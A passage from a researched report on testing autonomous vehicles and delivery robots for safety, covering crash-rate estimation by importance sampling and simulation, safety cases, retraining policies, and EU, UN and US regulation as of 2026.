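where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the real probability of the scene in that run, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

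Deciding which scenes to make more common is harder in traffic, because a crash can follow from a sequence of ordinary moves by several drivers. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) cites early studies that applied importance sampling to single manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or following another car. It also cites *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), which used reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding traffic when to make a dangerous move. This method left uneventful moments out of the training data, so training focused on the few moments when the learner's choice affected the risk of a crash.

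Newer methods adapt the test to the car. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites two such methods from 2025. One extends dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments, and the other uses adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search in which each new scene depends on the last. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a *risk field*, a map of the danger around the car, to give a learner feedback even without a crash.

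Searches like these are good at finding faults, but they don't measure the collision rate in real traffic. If simulated drivers cut in far more aggressively than people do, testers need to know how often real drivers cut in that way before they can reweight the crashes to estimate that rate.

### What reweighting cannot repair

The estimate of 5 per million assumes that ordinary deliveries are harmless, and the test hardly checks this. Only 1,000 of the 2,000 runs were ordinary, and each of those has a weight of about 2. A single collision among them would have raised the estimate to about 1,000 per million. Completing 1,000 runs without a collision rules out only rates above 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. The accuracy of the low estimate therefore depends on how well the testers knew which deliveries were dangerous.

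The real frequency of each scene has to come from outside the simulator. If people actually step out on one delivery in 2,000 and the robot hits 5% of them, the true rate is 25 collisions per million deliveries, and no amount of simulation would reveal that the assumed frequency was wrong. The transfer gap causes another error, since a robot that hits 5% of simulated pedestrians may hit 10% of real ones.

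Running more simulations can't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the robot meets a glass door on one delivery in 100,000 and hits it half the time. This adds 5 collisions per million deliveries, doubling the rate to 10. If the simulator contains no glass doors, their probability there is zero, so testers can't make them more common. The estimate is about 5, give or take 0.7, after 2,000 runs. After 200,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.07, but the estimate is still 5 and the true rate is 10.

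### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence so that each can make up for the weaknesses of the others. For the person behind the van, a company could watch real streets to learn how often people step out, and use a track to test whether the robot stops for a dummy. If it stops in 60 independent track runs, the failure rate in such encounters is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. If one delivery in 10,000 includes such an encounter, the collision rate from this hazard is below 4.9 per million deliveries. The robot would need about 615,000 ordinary deliveries without a collision to show the same limit. Simulation can then cover speeds, lighting and angles between those tested on the track.

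This argument covers only one hazard. It also assumes that the dummy looks like a real person to the robot's sensors and that people step out as often on new streets as on those the company watched.

Two standards guide companies in building such arguments. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to recognise a person in a costume. Under this standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenes through analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case. It sets out what the case should address, including how the company will notice after launch that an assumption was wrong, but sets no required test mileage or pass mark. Neither standard can guarantee that the list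 of hazards is complete.

### A policy that changes after its tests

All these calculations apply to a fixed policy. Suppose 300 runs without a collision show that the corridor robot's collision rate is below 1%, and the robot then learns from that day's takeovers. The new policy has not driven any of the 300 runs, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to it. It will probably behave like the old one in most situations, but it may have forgotten some of what it had learned about danger, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong player did.

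A robot that makes fifty deliveries a day and retrains every night collects at most fifty runs with each policy. Even if it never hits anything, those runs cannot bring the upper limit on that policy's collision rate below 5.8%.

Developers can rerun a fixed set of scenes after each update, which would catch a policy that can no longer handle one of them. But if they keep retraining until the policy passes, they are fitting it to the test, and passing becomes weaker evidence of how it will handle new scenes. Keeping the same safety filter helps somewhat, because the theorem about perfect filters holds for any policy. But real filters are not perfect, and Cinun and Hu's robot failed far more often with one policy than with another, even with the same filter. The whole machine therefore needs new tests when the policy changes.

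The most practical arrangement is to freeze the policy while it is in use, collect takeovers, retrain a copy and test that copy before release. EU law on driverless vehicles seems to fit this pattern. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to identify the approved software version, follow UN rules for updates, and ensure that the vehicle's records show which version was running when an event occurred. Manufacturers must also report changes that affect their safety management certificate, and the authority decides whether new checks are necessary. If a policy changed itself every night, manufacturers would presumably have to identify and record each night's version separately.

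### What the European Union accepts

The same regulation applies to fully automated vehicles that work in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Testing for approval can use simulation, tracks and public roads, but "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road.

On the track, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The road tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones if the vehicle may encounter them in operation. Waymo's cars failed at this kind of scene in California. Passing a scene once shows that a vehicle can handle it, but is little evidence of how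 often it would fail.

A manufacturer that uses simulation has to show that the simulator is credible:

- It documents the simulator's assumptions and limits, checks the code, and identifies the inputs that change the results most.
- It compares simulated and real results, using measures such as detection rate, time to collision or the moment when braking begins.
- It estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds safety margins where necessary.

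The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own. The outcome determines which uses of the simulator count as evidence.

These checks address a problem found by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which is that few studies compare simulation and reality in terms of safety. However, the manufacturer proposes and justifies how much the two may differ, so one company's simulator may face a looser test than another's. The regulation also requires enough validation scenes for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenes outside that set. This is hard to demonstrate, since even switching on a safety filter made Yoo and colleagues' simulator much less accurate about collisions with fixed objects.

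For overall safety, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the calculation used for RAND's miles, confirming that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. EU law limits most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, and 1,500 vehicles each working eight hours a day would take almost seven years to accumulate those hours. The evidence available at approval therefore cannot confirm that the limit is met. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicles perform on the road as they did in the assessment.

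In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, but did not change the simulator checks.

### What the United Nations has adopted

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws.

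The binding text was not yet law in December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. Countries then have six months to object, so the text can't count as adopted before late January 2027.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved by the forum, waiting for the objection period to end |
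| UN Global Technical Regulation | Approved by the forum, no effect until a country adopts it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| US federal rule on automated driving safety | In preparation |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Published standards, not laws in themselves |

Under both UN texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver used in RAND's calculation and Waymo's comparison. The evidence goes into a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists simulation, track tests, real-world tests and monitoring after launch. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from June describes a proposed addition to the global text that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.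 The separate UN regulation for driver assistance systems, which a person must supervise at all times, also contains principles for judging whether a simulator is credible.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the global text does not prescribe a single measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense because a handful of tests without a failure can prove little. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

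Guidance on what evidence to provide could reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance that was still in draft, with further work due by September.

### Federal policy in the United States

No US federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked for public comments on the UN's global text. If the text is approved, each country in the treaty is expected to begin the process of bringing some or all of it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it can't do so only has to notify the forum in writing.

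*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that by July the federal government was responding to mishaps by working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA planned to begin in October by asking the public how to assess driving skills with objective, repeatable tests. Such tests would make companies easier to compare than separate safety cases do. But as with any fixed list of scenes, developers could train for the tests, and the tests might omit an important hazard.

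### Gaps that critics see

The International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as a "definitive validation" of the technology. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called for further refinement as the systems mature.

Companies also disagree with RAND's approach of counting miles. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets Regulation 185 as requiring manufacturers to show that their tests cover the conditions in which a vehicle will operate, and argues that miles driven don't count as evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. A million miles on an empty motorway do reveal little about city streets. But driving on real roads can reveal hazards that nobody listed, and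 coverage only shows that testers tried the scenes on their list.

The rules also offer little guidance for the small robots that produced much of the evidence about learning from takeovers. Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category.
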